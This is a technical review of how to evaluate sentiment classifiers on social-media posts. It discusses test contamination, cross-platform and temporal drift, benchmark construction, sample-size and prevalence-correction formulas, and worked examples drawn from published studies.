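A hypothetical model scores 85% on unseen reviews and 65% on unseen tweets. If a fifth of the tweets are contaminated and the model gets 95% of those right, its score on tweets rises to 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 95 = 71%. With no contaminated reviews, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. If a fifth of the reviews are also contaminated in the same way, their score rises to 87% and the gap is 16 points. Equal contamination still narrows the gap because the tweet score starts further below 95%.

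Reviews and tweets may not be equally contaminated, though. A review often appears on the web next to its star rating, so training data from ordinary web pages can include both the text and the label. A tweet's benchmark label appears only in copies of the dataset. If reviews are more contaminated, memorization can make the gap look larger than it is.

Researchers can look for contamination in several ways:

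- **Searching the training data.** Developers can search it for long runs of words from the test set. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models. A match also doesn't prove that the model saw the label, since people quote and repost tweets.
- **Completing a test text.** The researcher gives the model the first half of a post and asks for the rest. An exact continuation of unusual wording is strong evidence of memory. A failure is weak evidence against it, because a model can remember a label without being able to recite the text.
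- **Comparing orders.** If a dataset's order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to find that order more probable than a shuffled one. The published order would beat 99 random shuffles only 1% of the time by chance. This test requires access to the model's probabilities.
- **Rewording the posts.** A large fall in accuracy on reworded posts suggests memory. People have to check that the sentiment is unchanged, and removing slang or a joke may change the difficulty as well.

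Yuan and colleagues point out that time is the only distribution shift anyone can be sure of for such models. They call for test data released after the training cutoff, the date when collection of the training text ended. A model can't have memorised posts written after that date. New labels for old posts also help, since the model may have seen the posts but not the new labels.

A model may score lower on new posts because they are harder or use newer words, so a drop alone doesn't prove contamination. A second model whose training data is known to exclude the test posts gives a rough check. In an invented example, a prompted model scores 75% on old tweets and 68% on new ones, while the second model scores 68% and 66%. The prompted model fell by 7 points and the second by 2, so memorization could explain about 5 points of the prompted model's score on old tweets. This assumes that the change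 in posts affects both models equally.

Developers may update a model or train it further on text newer than its original cutoff, so researchers should record the exact version and the latest date of any training data. They should also turn off web search and remove reposts of older messages from the test posts. Once researchers publish the test posts and labels, later models may train on them.

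## Does a score on one set of posts hold for other and later posts?

Review benchmarks predict performance on posts poorly. Testing on tweets removes the shift from reviews to tweets, but a Twitter benchmark still covers only particular topics, one platform and a few years. Scores often fall by several points on a different set of posts, and sometimes by 20 or more. For example, the networks that von Grünigen and colleagues trained on one Twitter dataset scored 14 to 21 points lower on a second dataset than the network trained on that second dataset.

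### From general tweets to one topic

Mozetič and colleagues took a classifier trained on about 90,000 general English tweets and tested it on tweets about environmental issues, such as climate change and fracking. They compared it with a classifier trained on only about 20,000 environmental tweets. (An alpha of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.)

| Measure on environmental tweets | Trained on general tweets | Trained on environmental tweets |
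| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha | 0.243 | 0.397 |
| Average F1, positive and negative | 0.344 | 0.429 |
| Accuracy | 0.604 | 0.556 |

The smaller, specialised training set gave higher alpha and F1 but lower accuracy. About 60% of the labels on the environmental tweets are neutral, so labelling every tweet neutral would be about as accurate as using the general classifier. Mozetič and colleagues conclude that accuracy is misleading when there are three ordered classes.

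Topic may not explain the whole difference in alpha. The two classifiers were different types of support vector machine, and the labels may not mean quite the same thing. Annotators labelled the general tweets by the writer's emotional attitude, while the environmental labels concern leanings towards environmental issues. An angry tweet in favour of a fracking ban could be negative under the general labels and positive under the environmental ones. Only the specialised classifier could have learned the environmental labelling.

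### From one platform to another

The best-known case of successful transfer is the 2013 SemEval system of Mohammad and colleagues, which scored almost as well on mobile-phone text messages (68.46) as on tweets (69.02). It came first on both, without training or tuning on text messages.

Text messages are short and informal, like social-media posts, but they are a different kind of text. The organisers, Nakov and colleagues, had crowd workers label both kinds, so the labelling probably changed much less than it does between reviews and tweets. That could be one reason the loss was so small. Nobody trained a system on text messages for comparison, so the target drop is unknown.

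The two scores are almost equal, but the parts of the system contributed very differently. Mohammad and colleagues removed one part at a time and measured how far the score fell.

| Part removed | Points lost on tweets | Points lost on text messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both word lists learned from tweets | 5.24 | 1.34 |
| Only the word list learned from hashtags | 3.80 | −1.82 |
| Word lists made by hand | 1.57 | 2.82 |
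| Sequences of words and characters | 7.25 | 1.19 |

The hashtag list came from 775,000 tweets containing tags such as #good and #terrible. It added 3.80 points on tweets, but the system did better on text messages without it. There were only 2,094 messages, so that reversal could be due to chance. The smaller benefit from both learned lists still suggests that an improvement can shrink from one kind of text to a similar one even when the overall score barely changes.

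*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) found substantially larger losses between social networks than between financial assets on one platform. It trained sentiment models on posts about Bitcoin from StockTwits, a social network for investors, and tested them on tweets about Bitcoin in the same language. Accuracy fell by about 3 to 21 points, depending on the model and on whether it used words, emoji or both. These figures compare accuracy on tweets with accuracy on StockTwits posts, so some of the loss may come from the tweets being harder to classify.

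Scores fell most for models that used only words. XLM-R, a multilingual model, had almost no drop when it used only emoji, and adding emoji to the words reduced the drop for every family of models. Removing emoji to "clean" the posts could therefore remove the cues that transfer best, at least in posts about investments.

Most of the evidence for Reddit comes from related tasks. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026), classifiers for mental-health posts lost more than 30% of their AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks texts, on emotion datasets from Reddit and Twitter. The labels changed along with the platform, so this drop is weak evidence about sentiment. Direct tests of Twitter sentiment models on newer networks, such as Bluesky and Threads, are hard to find.

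Unequal accuracy also makes comparisons between platforms unreliable. Suppose 40% of posts are negative on both Twitter and Reddit, and a classifier wrongly calls 10% of the other posts negative on each. If it finds 80% of the negative tweets but only 50% of the negative Reddit posts, it will report:

Twitter: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38% negative

Reddit: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% negative

The 12-point difference comes entirely from the classifier. Ikram and Haig (2026), in *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?*, note that researchers routinely interpret such gaps as differences in public opinion. They propose a six-step protocol for checking whether scores mean the same thing on each platform, which includes choosing anchor events in advance and comparing two classifiers. Their motivating case covers 255,446 comments on British economic policy from Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and Quora.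 They leave the full test on all four platforms to a follow-up study.

### Training on one period and testing on later ones

A temporal test trains a classifier on posts from one period and tests it on posts from the same period and from later ones. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) stresses that the topics, annotation instructions and mix of classes should stay the same. Otherwise a fall in score between 2016 and 2021 might only mean that the older tweets were about phones and the newer ones about elections.

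A random split puts posts from the same periods in both the training and test sets. *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?* (2018) compared ways of estimating the performance of 138 Twitter sentiment models. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out one part of the data for testing and trains on the rest, tended to overestimate performance on new tweets. Methods that always test on tweets later than the training data tended to underestimate it. Holding out random tweets gave significantly worse estimates than holding out blocks of consecutive tweets, probably because random selection puts tweets about the same event in both sets.

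LongEval, a 2023 competition, applied the temporal design to sentiment. Its training set contained 49,608 automatically labelled tweets from 2014 to 2016 (Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues, 2023, *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab on Longitudinal Evaluation*). Crowd workers labelled three test sets of 908 tweets each, from 2016, 2018 and 2021. The task had two classes. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100.

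| System | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisers' RoBERTa baseline | 74.6 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Pablojmed | 73.8 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Cordyceps | 72.5 | 67.7 | 67.5 |
| saroyehun | 72.0 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| pakapro | 50.3 | 46.5 | 49.1 |

Every system did worse on the later tweets. The baseline lost 9.1 points by 2021, about four times the standard error of the difference if F1 varies about as much as accuracy does. But three of the five systems did better on the 2021 tweets than on the 2018 tweets, so the loss did not grow steadily. The score of pakapro, which did about as well as random guessing, changed by almost four points between years, so changes of that size may mean little.

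The ranking also changed. The baseline came first in 2016 and 2018, but its score fell the most of any system, and in 2021 it came fourth, 4.2 points behind Pablojmed. Pablojmed was apparently the entry described in *The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis* (Medina-Alias and Şimşek, 2023), which studied large generative models such as GPT-3 and T5.

Alkhalifa and colleagues also ranked systems by how little their scores fell, and pakapro had the smallest average drop. The score of a classifier that starts near chance has little room to fall, so a small drop is useful only alongside a good score.

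No LongEval system trained on labelled tweets from 2018 or 2021, so LongEval can't show how much of the loss training on such tweets would recover. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, came closer to measuring this. For each of five tasks, they fine-tuned ten language models on older tweets, then on an equally large mixture that included some tweets from the test period. The last column of the table is calculated from their dataset sizes.

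| Task | Average points gained from newer tweets | Share of newer tweets in the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 4.5 | 32% |
| Finding names | 2.4 | 31% |
| Working out what a name refers to | 1.7 | 46% |
| Topic | 0.8 | 22% |
| Sentiment | −0.1 | 17% |

Ushio and Camacho-Collados conclude that time matters most in tasks that depend on names and events. It matters less for sentiment, which readers can usually judge from the surrounding words. Many of the tweets in their hate-speech data are about one television cooking contest, which makes familiarity with recent events unusually useful for that task.

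The result for sentiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Five sixths of the training set described as up to date was still old, and the two tasks with the smallest gains also had the smallest shares of new tweets. The test tweets were from 2018, and the pretraining data for all ten models already included unlabelled text from that period. The test set also appears to be LongEval's practice set, which had automatic labels. On those labels, the LongEval baseline lost only 2.7 points between 2016 and 2018, so newer training data had little loss to recover.

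Language on Twitter changes within a year or two. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) updated a language model every three months with 4.2 million new tweets. They hid each word of a tweet in turn and measured how well the model predicted it. The score, called pseudo-perplexity, is lower when the predictions are better.

The model trained up to early 2020 scored 4.52 on tweets from that quarter and 5.14 on tweets from late 2021, almost 14% worse. A model updated to late 2021 scored 4.46 on the later tweets, so those tweets were not inherently harder. The updated model was also trained on about a third more tweets, which may explain part of its advantage.

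Worse word prediction is a sign of covariate shift, but it doesn't necessarily cause sentiment errors. A model may fail to predict the name of a new phone and still correctly label a post attacking it as negative. Loureiro and colleagues tested sentiment only on tweets from 2017 or earlier, where their 2019 model scored 73.2 and their 2021 model scored 73.7.

### Drops during major events

Events can change what people write about much faster than language ordinarily changes. Mozetič and colleagues fed Portuguese tweets to a classifier in the order they were posted, 10,000 at a time, and repeated the cross-validation at each stage. Alpha reached 0.394 after 50,000 tweets. Then the government approved new austerity measures in November 2013, many angry tweets followed, and alpha dropped considerably. Alpha returned to its earlier level after about 100,000 more tweets. One person labelled all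 these tweets, so a change in that person's standards could also have contributed to the drop.

Bansal and Gangwani (2025), in *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models*, report drops in accuracy during major events. They ran three ready-made models on 9,874 tweets about COVID-19 and 2,405 Reddit posts about the 2020 American election. Average accuracy was 73.2% on the tweets and 80.9% on the Reddit posts. The largest drops were 23.4% and 15.6%, but the paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points.

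The 23.4% figure is the largest drop, not a typical one. The COVID-19 tweets date from January to June 2020, or about 55 a day if spread evenly. If the drops refer to single days, the standard error of a day's accuracy is about 6 points. Over so many days, a model whose true accuracy never changed could then be expected to have one day about 16 points below average by chance. The paper's range of 15.6% to 23.4% for the maximum drop doesn't measure this uncertainty, because the two numbers are the maxima for its two datasets. The overall effect size was small (Cohen's d of 0.175).

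Bansal and Gangwani describe the labels as human-annotated but don't say who made them, how many people read each post or what instructions they followed. If the annotators found the pandemic tweets harder to judge, measured accuracy could fall even if the models identified sentiment just as well.

The study also doesn't separate the effect of time from that of topic. Testing the models on tweets about other subjects from the same months would show whether accuracy fell there too. Comparing them with a model trained on labelled pandemic tweets would show how much of the loss came from failed transfer. Without either comparison, the results show that accuracy can vary during an event, but not that the models had become out of date.

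### How posts get into a benchmark

The choice of posts also affects the score. SemEval filtered posts for sentiment words, and other collections use different filters.

For TimeLMs, Loureiro and colleagues collected posts by searching for very common words at five-minute intervals, which makes the sample less tied to any topic. They left out retweets, quotes, links, media posts, advertisements and near-duplicates. They also removed everything from the most active 1% of users because they assumed many of these users were bots. These exclusions make sense for training a language model, but a company monitoring complaints would see many of the excluded posts.

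LongEval's filters were stricter. Alkhalifa and colleagues removed replies, posts with links, and posts of fewer than five words or more than 140 characters, and deleted all emoji from the rest. They sampled equal numbers from each month and used the automatic labels to balance positive and negative tweets. These steps make the years easier to compare but hide some real changes. For example, Twitter doubled its usual length limit to 280 characters in 2017, but LongEval's later test sets exclude the longer tweets that followed.

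Even the filtered tweets were often unclear. All five workers agreed on only 8.5% of them, and for 22.5% the most popular label had just two votes.

Sampling from only one period can also distort a benchmark. Mozetič and colleagues collected more than three million environmental tweets but labelled a sample from the first phase of the collection. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment of the labelled tweets was −0.137, while the classifier's average for the whole collection was +0.015. Some of that difference could be the classifier's own error, but the researchers concluded that the early sample wasn't representative.

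Tweets can also disappear after researchers label them. In 2013, teams in the SemEval competition received only the ID numbers of the training tweets and had to download the texts themselves. Mohammad and colleagues could download only 8,258 of the tweets, so teams that downloaded at different times may have trained on different data. The missing tweets are unlikely to be a random sample, because people delete posts they regret and platforms remove abusive ones.

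Sharing the texts directly solves this problem, but Twitter's rules limit how many can be shared. Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) therefore released at most 50,000 tweets per task in *TweetEval*. Their training set for predicting emoji was about a tenth the size of the original, which was shared as tweet IDs. Tweets have since become harder to collect because in 2023 Twitter closed the academic interface that both LongEval and TimeLMs relied on.

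### What TweetEval and SuperTweetEval cover

TweetEval combines seven tweet-classification tasks, including sentiment, irony and hate speech. *SuperTweetEval* (Antypas, Ushio and colleagues, 2023) has 12 tasks, with new ones such as question answering and judging how similar two tweets are. Both benchmarks take their sentiment data from the 2017 SemEval task run by Rosenthal and colleagues.

| | TweetEval | SuperTweetEval |
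| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment labels | Three, for the whole tweet | Five, towards a named topic |
| Training tweets | 45,389 | 26,632 |
| Test tweets | 11,906 | 12,379 |
| Score | Average recall over the classes | 1 minus the average error in steps on the scale, with each class counting equally |

Either is a better guide than a review benchmark for choosing a tweet classifier. TweetEval, for instance, can show the benefit of training on tweets. On its sentiment task, RoBERTa averaged 71.3 over three training runs, and 72.6 after further pretraining on 60 million tweets. A model pretrained only on those tweets scored 69.1, so general text was useful too.

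In SuperTweetEval, the best fine-tuned model scored 54.7 on sentiment, which means its average error was a little under half a step on the sentiment scale. GPT-3.5 scored 43.0 with no examples and 41.2 with a few. Antypas and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5's training data may have included some of the test data, which would make its true score even lower. These results date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models.

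Both benchmarks contain only English tweets, and each has one dataset per task. Because their sentiment tweets come from the same competition, a gain on both is weaker evidence than a gain on two independently collected datasets. Barbieri and colleagues warn that the datasets are biased subsamples and that models trained on them may not work in other settings.

Neither TweetEval nor SuperTweetEval is designed to test sentiment over time. SuperTweetEval has four tasks with data from different periods, but sentiment isn't one of them. On TweetEval's hate-speech task, though, the further-pretrained RoBERTa scored 77.8 on the validation set and 52.3 on the test set. Barbieri and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the two sets coming from different periods and therefore covering different topics.

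## How should an improvement be tested before it is claimed?

Anyone who claims an improvement on social-media posts should first measure it on such posts. This requires a random sample of posts, human labels, and predictions from both the old and new systems. A few hundred posts are enough to estimate roughly how well a review-trained classifier works, but confirming a gain of two or three points usually takes more than a thousand.

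| Step | Reason | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Define the posts that the claim is about | Scores vary between topics, platforms and years | An hour or two of discussion |
| 2. Draw a random sample of them | Hand-picked or filtered posts may be easier or harder than the rest | Access to the full stream of posts |
| 3. Write the label rules | "Neutral" and "negative" mean different things in different datasets | About a day, with some trial labelling |
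| 4. Have two people label every post | One person's habits can pass for the truth | 15 hours for 900 posts |
| 5. Run the old system, the new one and some baselines | A weak comparison can create a gain | A few hours of computing, plus labelled training posts for one of the baselines |
| 6. Report each domain separately | An average can hide a loss | More labelled posts, since each domain needs its own sample |

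The times are rough, and the 15 hours assume 30 seconds per label.

### Which posts, and how many

The definition should name the platform, language, dates and topics, and say whether replies, reposts and posts with links count. It should also say whether the unit is a post or a view. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest that estimates how many views go to content that breaks the rules:

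share of views = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

A class's share of posts can differ from its share of views. Suppose 10% of posts are negative, and negative posts average 50 views while the others average 10. Negative posts then get about 36% of the views. A company worried about its reputation may care more about the share of views, while a political scientist counting opinions may care more about the share of posts.

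In a random sample, every post in the population has a known chance of selection. Researchers who can access a platform only through its search function can sample only the posts it returns, so their claim should be about those posts.

The sample size follows from the standard error of an accuracy. For a system with accuracy p, setting the 95% margin m to 1.96 standard errors and solving for the number of posts n gives

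n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

At an accuracy of about 70%, a margin of error of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 320 posts, and a margin of 3 points requires 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0009, or about 900. Halving the margin always requires four times as many posts. The size of the platform hardly matters, because 900 random posts are about as informative about 100 million posts as about 100,000.

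A small gain takes more posts than that. Suppose exactly one of the two systems is right on a share d of the posts, and the true gain is g. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a paired test, the sample size is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

When d = 13%, detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 1,100 labeled posts, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 10,000, which few teams can afford to label. A team that can label only 900 posts should decide in advance not to claim one-point gains.

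Rare classes also need more posts. If 10% of posts are negative, a sample of 900 contains only about 90 negative ones, and a recall of 60% has a margin of error of 10 points. Dobi and colleagues face a harder version of this problem because few posts break the rules. They use an existing model's risk scores to sample suspicious posts more often, then weight each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection. The scores affect which posts are sampled but not how they are labelled, and every post has some chance of selection. The same method would work for complaints, although very uneven weights make the estimate less precise.

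### Labelling the sample

The labelling rules should cover what the sentiment is about, where neutral ends, and what to do with mixed or sarcastic posts. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends defining every label value and reporting how the definitions changed during labelling. Researchers should fix the rules before anyone sees the systems' answers, because later changes could favour whichever system they prefer.

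*What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) is a good example of how to do the labelling, though it concerns the opposite shift, from tweets to reviews. The study applied a Twitter-trained RoBERTa to 17,012 app-store reviews and used star ratings as a rough check on all of them. For a better check, two people independently labelled 300 reviews from the text alone, without seeing the stars or the classifier's answers.

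A language model can label posts much more cheaply than people can. At Pinterest it cut the cost by more than a factor of ten, but Dobi and colleagues still compare its labels with the majority vote of three people before they launch a new measure. Machine labels are riskier when the aim is to compare two systems, because a system that makes the same mistakes as the labeller has those mistakes scored as correct.

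Ikram and Haig report a macro-F1 of 0.878 for a BERT classifier on comments about British economic policy. However, both the training labels and the reference labels came from VADER, a sentiment tool based on a word list, and 90% of the comments used for the score had been in the training data. The classifier found more positive comments than negative or neutral ones in every policy category, which Ikram and Haig consider implausible during a cost-of-living crisis.

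### Baselines and a table of domains

The old and new systems should have the same tuning budget and classify the same posts, so that a paired test is possible. They should also be compared with simpler options that are open to users who can't label posts, such as pooling several existing datasets or prompting a language model.

Pooling several training datasets can raise accuracy on an unseen dataset more than a new training method does. *Modular Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Card and Jurafsky, 2022) reports results on five two-class sentiment datasets, comprising two of tweets, two of reviews and SST. RoBERTa's average accuracy was 80.3% when it was trained on four of the datasets and tested on the fifth, but 62.2% when it was trained on one and tested on the rest. A new method that added 10 points to single-source training would therefore still be about 8 points below pooling. Part of pooling's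 advantage probably comes from the larger amount of training data. Also, when the test set was one of the Twitter datasets, the pool included the other, so the model had already trained on tweets.

Comparing a trained classifier with a prompted baseline can reveal that training on reviews has reduced accuracy on tweets. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, asked Phi-3.5, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, whether texts were positive. It was right on 91% of IMDb film reviews and 76% of SemEval tweets, with neutral tweets removed and the two classes balanced. Schmaltz then trained a small network on film reviews, using Phi-3.5's internal states as input. Accuracy rose to 96% on film reviews but fell to 59% on tweets.

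A version of that network with a different output layer and training objective also scored 96% on film reviews, but scored 88% on tweets, 29 points higher than the original network. Each figure comes from one selected training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The prompt also described every text as a movie review, which may have lowered the scores on tweets.

Researchers can show results for several domains in a source-by-target table, with a row for each kind of training text and a column for each kind of test text. In this invented example, each cell gives the accuracy of the old system and then the new one.

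| Trained on | Tested on reviews | Tested on tweets | Tested on Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews | 90 / 94 | 62 / 66 | 64 / 62 |
| Tweets | 80 / 81 | 76 / 76 | 65 / 66 |
| Reddit | 78 / 79 | 68 / 67 | 66 / 67 |

Averaged over all nine cells, the new system improves accuracy from 72.1% to 73.1%. The average doesn't show that the review-trained system loses 2 points on Reddit, or how much room there is for improvement. On tweets, the new review-trained system gains 4 points but is still 10 points behind a tweet-trained one, so labelled tweets would help more than the new method. On Reddit, the old review-trained system is only 2 points behind a Reddit-trained one. Its low score there is mostly due to difficult comments, so better transfer could raise it only slightly.

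The target-trained scores require the most labelling of any in the table, because each domain needs hundreds or thousands of labelled posts for training in addition to the test posts. Without these scores, researchers can still report the gain on each domain, but not the target drop. The score on reviews is a poor substitute for them. Calderon and colleagues found that, among fine-tuned sentiment models, the cross-domain score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the target-trained score and only 0.28 with the score on the source domain.

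### How errors change the totals

Many users want a total from a classifier, such as the share of posts that are negative. Let θ be the true share, r the share of negative posts that the classifier catches, and f the share of other posts that it wrongly calls negative. It will report

reported share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose 10% of posts are negative, and a classifier correctly labels 60% of them but also labels 20% of the other posts negative. The estimated negative share is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 24%, more than twice the true share. Posts wrongly labeled negative account for 18 of those 24 percentage points, because 90% of posts aren't negative.

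Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (reported share − f) / (r − f)

With the classifier's rates on posts, the corrected estimate is (24% − 20%) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 10%, which is right. With rates of 90% and 10% from a review benchmark, the estimate is (24% − 10%) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 17.5%, which is still 7.5 points too high.

A classifier that is more accurate on a benchmark with balanced classes can give a worse estimate of the share of negative posts. Suppose a new classifier catches 80% of negative posts and wrongly flags 25% of the others. Its accuracy on a balanced test set is 77.5%, compared with 70% for the old one. But when only 10% of posts are negative, it labels 0.8 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30.5% of them negative, which is even further from the true share than the old classifier's estimate.

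Errors can also make a change look smaller than it is. If the true share rises from 10% to 15%, the old classifier's estimate rises only from 24% to 26%. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) explains that simply counting a classifier's answers is likely to give a worse estimate the more the mix of classes differs from the training data.

The correction depends on whose labels define the rates. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a model to sort Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency by purpose. Correction lowered the share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%, and that of educational posts from 23.3% to 19.5%. The corrected educational share was 12.7% when only the first annotator's labels served as the reference, and 24.0% when only the second annotator's did. A study with a single annotator would have reported one of these figures without showing that the other was possible.

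*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r and f are close. If the rates in the earlier example came from a random sample of 900 labelled posts, the corrected share would be 10%, with a margin of about 7 points. Counting the negative posts in that sample would also give 10%, but with a margin of 2 points, so anyone who has labelled a random sample should use its share of negative posts directly.

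The same paper describes PPI++, which combines the two sources of information:

share = share in the labelled sample + λ × (reported share on all posts − reported share on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the classifier's answers track the labels. In the example, the best value is about 0.2, and the margin shrinks only from 1.96 to 1.88 points because the classifier is too weak to add much to 900 labels.

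The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful for later weeks or smaller topics that nobody has labelled, as long as r and f stay the same there. Dobi and colleagues estimate these rates on posts drawn with the same sampling design as the main estimate, because validation posts chosen for convenience may have different error rates. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the reported share. In the example, the false-alarm rate is more than eight tenths of the reported share.

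### Adapting a ready-made model

Many social scientists use sentiment models trained by other people, and may lack both the training data and the equipment to train them further. For such cases, Chen and colleagues divide the work between the producer, who builds a model designed to be adjusted, and the user, who supplies a little information about the new domain.

Their main method, DSBIAS, adjusts for the mix of classes:

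probabilities = softmax(log(class shares in the domain) + scores from the text)

Softmax turns the sums into probabilities. During training, the producer enters the class shares of each training domain, so the model learns how far a text's wording should shift its prediction from those shares. The user then enters the shares for the new domain. If a post's wording favours negative over positive by four to one and the classes are equally common, the probability that the post is negative is 80%. If only 10% of posts in the domain are negative, the odds fall to 4 × 1/9 and the probability to 31%, so the prediction changes to positive.

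On the five sentiment datasets, 250 labelled texts from the new domain were enough to raise RoBERTa's average accuracy from 78.9% to 81.9%. Fine-tuning on the same texts reached 83.1%, but it requires access to the model's parameters and leaves each research group with a slightly different model. When the task was to identify how news articles framed an issue, 100 labels brought accuracy within one percentage point of the accuracy achieved using the true class shares.

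Some of the gain may come from the change in training rather than from the adjustment. Another version of RoBERTa, which learned each training domain's class mix in a different way, reached 81.7% without using any information about the new domain. DSBIAS also addresses only label shift, so it can't supply the meaning of new slang or add a neutral class that the producer left out.

The same labels can be used to estimate the class shares and to measure accuracy. The user estimates the shares from one half of the labels, measures accuracy on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two accuracies. The final estimate of the shares can then use all the labels. Chen and colleagues advise users not to rely on accuracy figures from the producer's own domains, and to budget for evaluation labels from the start.

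### What can be done without labelled posts

Unlabelled posts can show that a model may do poorly on a new domain, but they can't confirm an improvement. The simplest sign is a difference in wording between the source and target domains, which tracked the target drop fairly well in Calderon and colleagues' fine-tuned sentiment models (rank correlation 0.73). A developer with ten possible target domains could use this difference to decide which to label first.

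However, a rank correlation doesn't show how many points a model will lose at a given divergence, and that study covered only reviews. The correlation was only 0.12 for few-shot models, so the measure is of little use for prompted systems. Seegmiller and Preum used several measures of divergence in their study of chatbot prompts, but they still trained models on the target data to find out how much the shift had reduced performance.

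Text divergence also can't detect a change in the labels. In Suzuki and colleagues' study, readers and writers often labelled the same posts differently, but every measure of text divergence would be zero because the posts are identical.

Another approach reweights the labelled reviews so that those most similar to posts count more, then estimates performance from them. This works only if the model's representation of the text captures every relevant difference between reviews and posts. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, derive a limit on how wrong the estimate can be when it doesn't:

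worst-case loss = adjusted loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The loss can be an error rate. Two terms come from the data: σ, which measures how poorly the visible features predict the model's errors, and ν, which grows as the reweighting becomes more uneven. The other three terms describe the hidden differences. C_Y measures how much these differences would help predict errors, C_D measures how much they would help tell the domains apart, and ρ measures how far those two effects coincide.

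The researcher has to choose these three values because they can't be determined from the data. In a hypothetical case with an adjusted error rate of 20% and σ × ν = 0.6, the worst-case error rate is 26% if the product of the hidden terms is 0.1, and 50% if it is 0.5. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some known features from a model, measuring how much they mattered, and using the result as a guide to how much the unobserved features might matter.

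Researchers tested GPT-4.1 on altered versions of mathematics problems and found that ordinary adjustment overestimated its performance. The worst-case estimate matched the true performance at some values of the hidden terms, but they needed labels from the target to find those values. They also trained hate-speech classifiers on Reddit comments for use on Gab, another social network. Performance on Gab improved when they planned for moderately strong hidden differences but fell when they planned for very strong ones.

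The method also assumes that every combination of text and hidden characteristics in the target data can occur in the source data. This assumption fails if the source texts have only star ratings and the target texts have labels from readers, so the bound doesn't cover one of the main differences between reviews and tweets.

A classifier can also abstain when a text looks unfamiliar, usually by keeping only high-confidence answers. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, Schmaltz's review-trained network kept its answers for 84% of film reviews, and 99% of those answers were correct. On tweets it kept 9%, of which 85% were correct, well below the 95% one would expect from the threshold.

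Schmaltz's alternative, SDM, takes three things into account:

- how many of the nearest training texts in a row have the predicted label and were also classified correctly
- how far away the nearest training text is
- how far the text is from the boundary between the classes

The system answered for 68% of the film reviews and about 1% of the tweets, and nearly all of those answers were right. This drop is a clear warning, and measuring it requires no labelled tweets. But a system that answers for only 1% of tweets is little use for classifying them, even if it makes few errors.

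Abstention can distort totals as well. Half of Schmaltz's test tweets were positive, but positive tweets made up at least two thirds of those that passed the ordinary confidence threshold. Anyone who counted only the confident answers would have overestimated the share of positive tweets.

### A film-review score as validation

Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration*, applied a sentiment model to transcripts of 751 online psychotherapy sessions with 94 clients. The model was a BERT fine-tuned on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They call its high accuracy on the two-class version of SST "an important validation" that it distinguishes positive from negative.

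The model's 93.1% accuracy on whole sentences shows that it can tell praise from criticism in film reviews, but not that it can interpret a client describing a bad week. The study also uses all five of the model's categories, and with five categories the model is 55.5% accurate even on film reviews.

Some of the model's labels in the sample transcript are doubtful. It labels as negative the client's remark that recent conversations "have really been eye opening" and another remark that there is now "less overwhelm". Neither these two remarks nor film reviews can show how often this happens.

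Faust and colleagues have direct evidence from the therapy sessions. They averaged each client's sentiment over the session and compared it with the OQ-45, an established questionnaire on psychological distress. The correlation was −0.31 with the overall score and −0.34 with symptom distress, so clients who reported more distress tended to speak more negatively. The therapists' sentiment had almost no correlation with the clients' scores.

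This is better support for the session score than any result on SST, but it is modest, since a correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in symptom distress. Averaging over a session can cancel random mistakes, so the session score may be useful even if many individual labels are wrong. Averaging won't cancel a systematic mistake, such as treating every mention of a problem as negative when the client is describing progress.

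Faust and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss metaphors and indirect expressions of distress. They report no comparison of its output with hand-labelled remarks from the sessions. Giving two labels to each of about 320 random client remarks would take five or six hours at 30 seconds a label, and would estimate the model's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. The labellers would need permission to read confidential transcripts, which could be harder to arrange than the hours of labelling.

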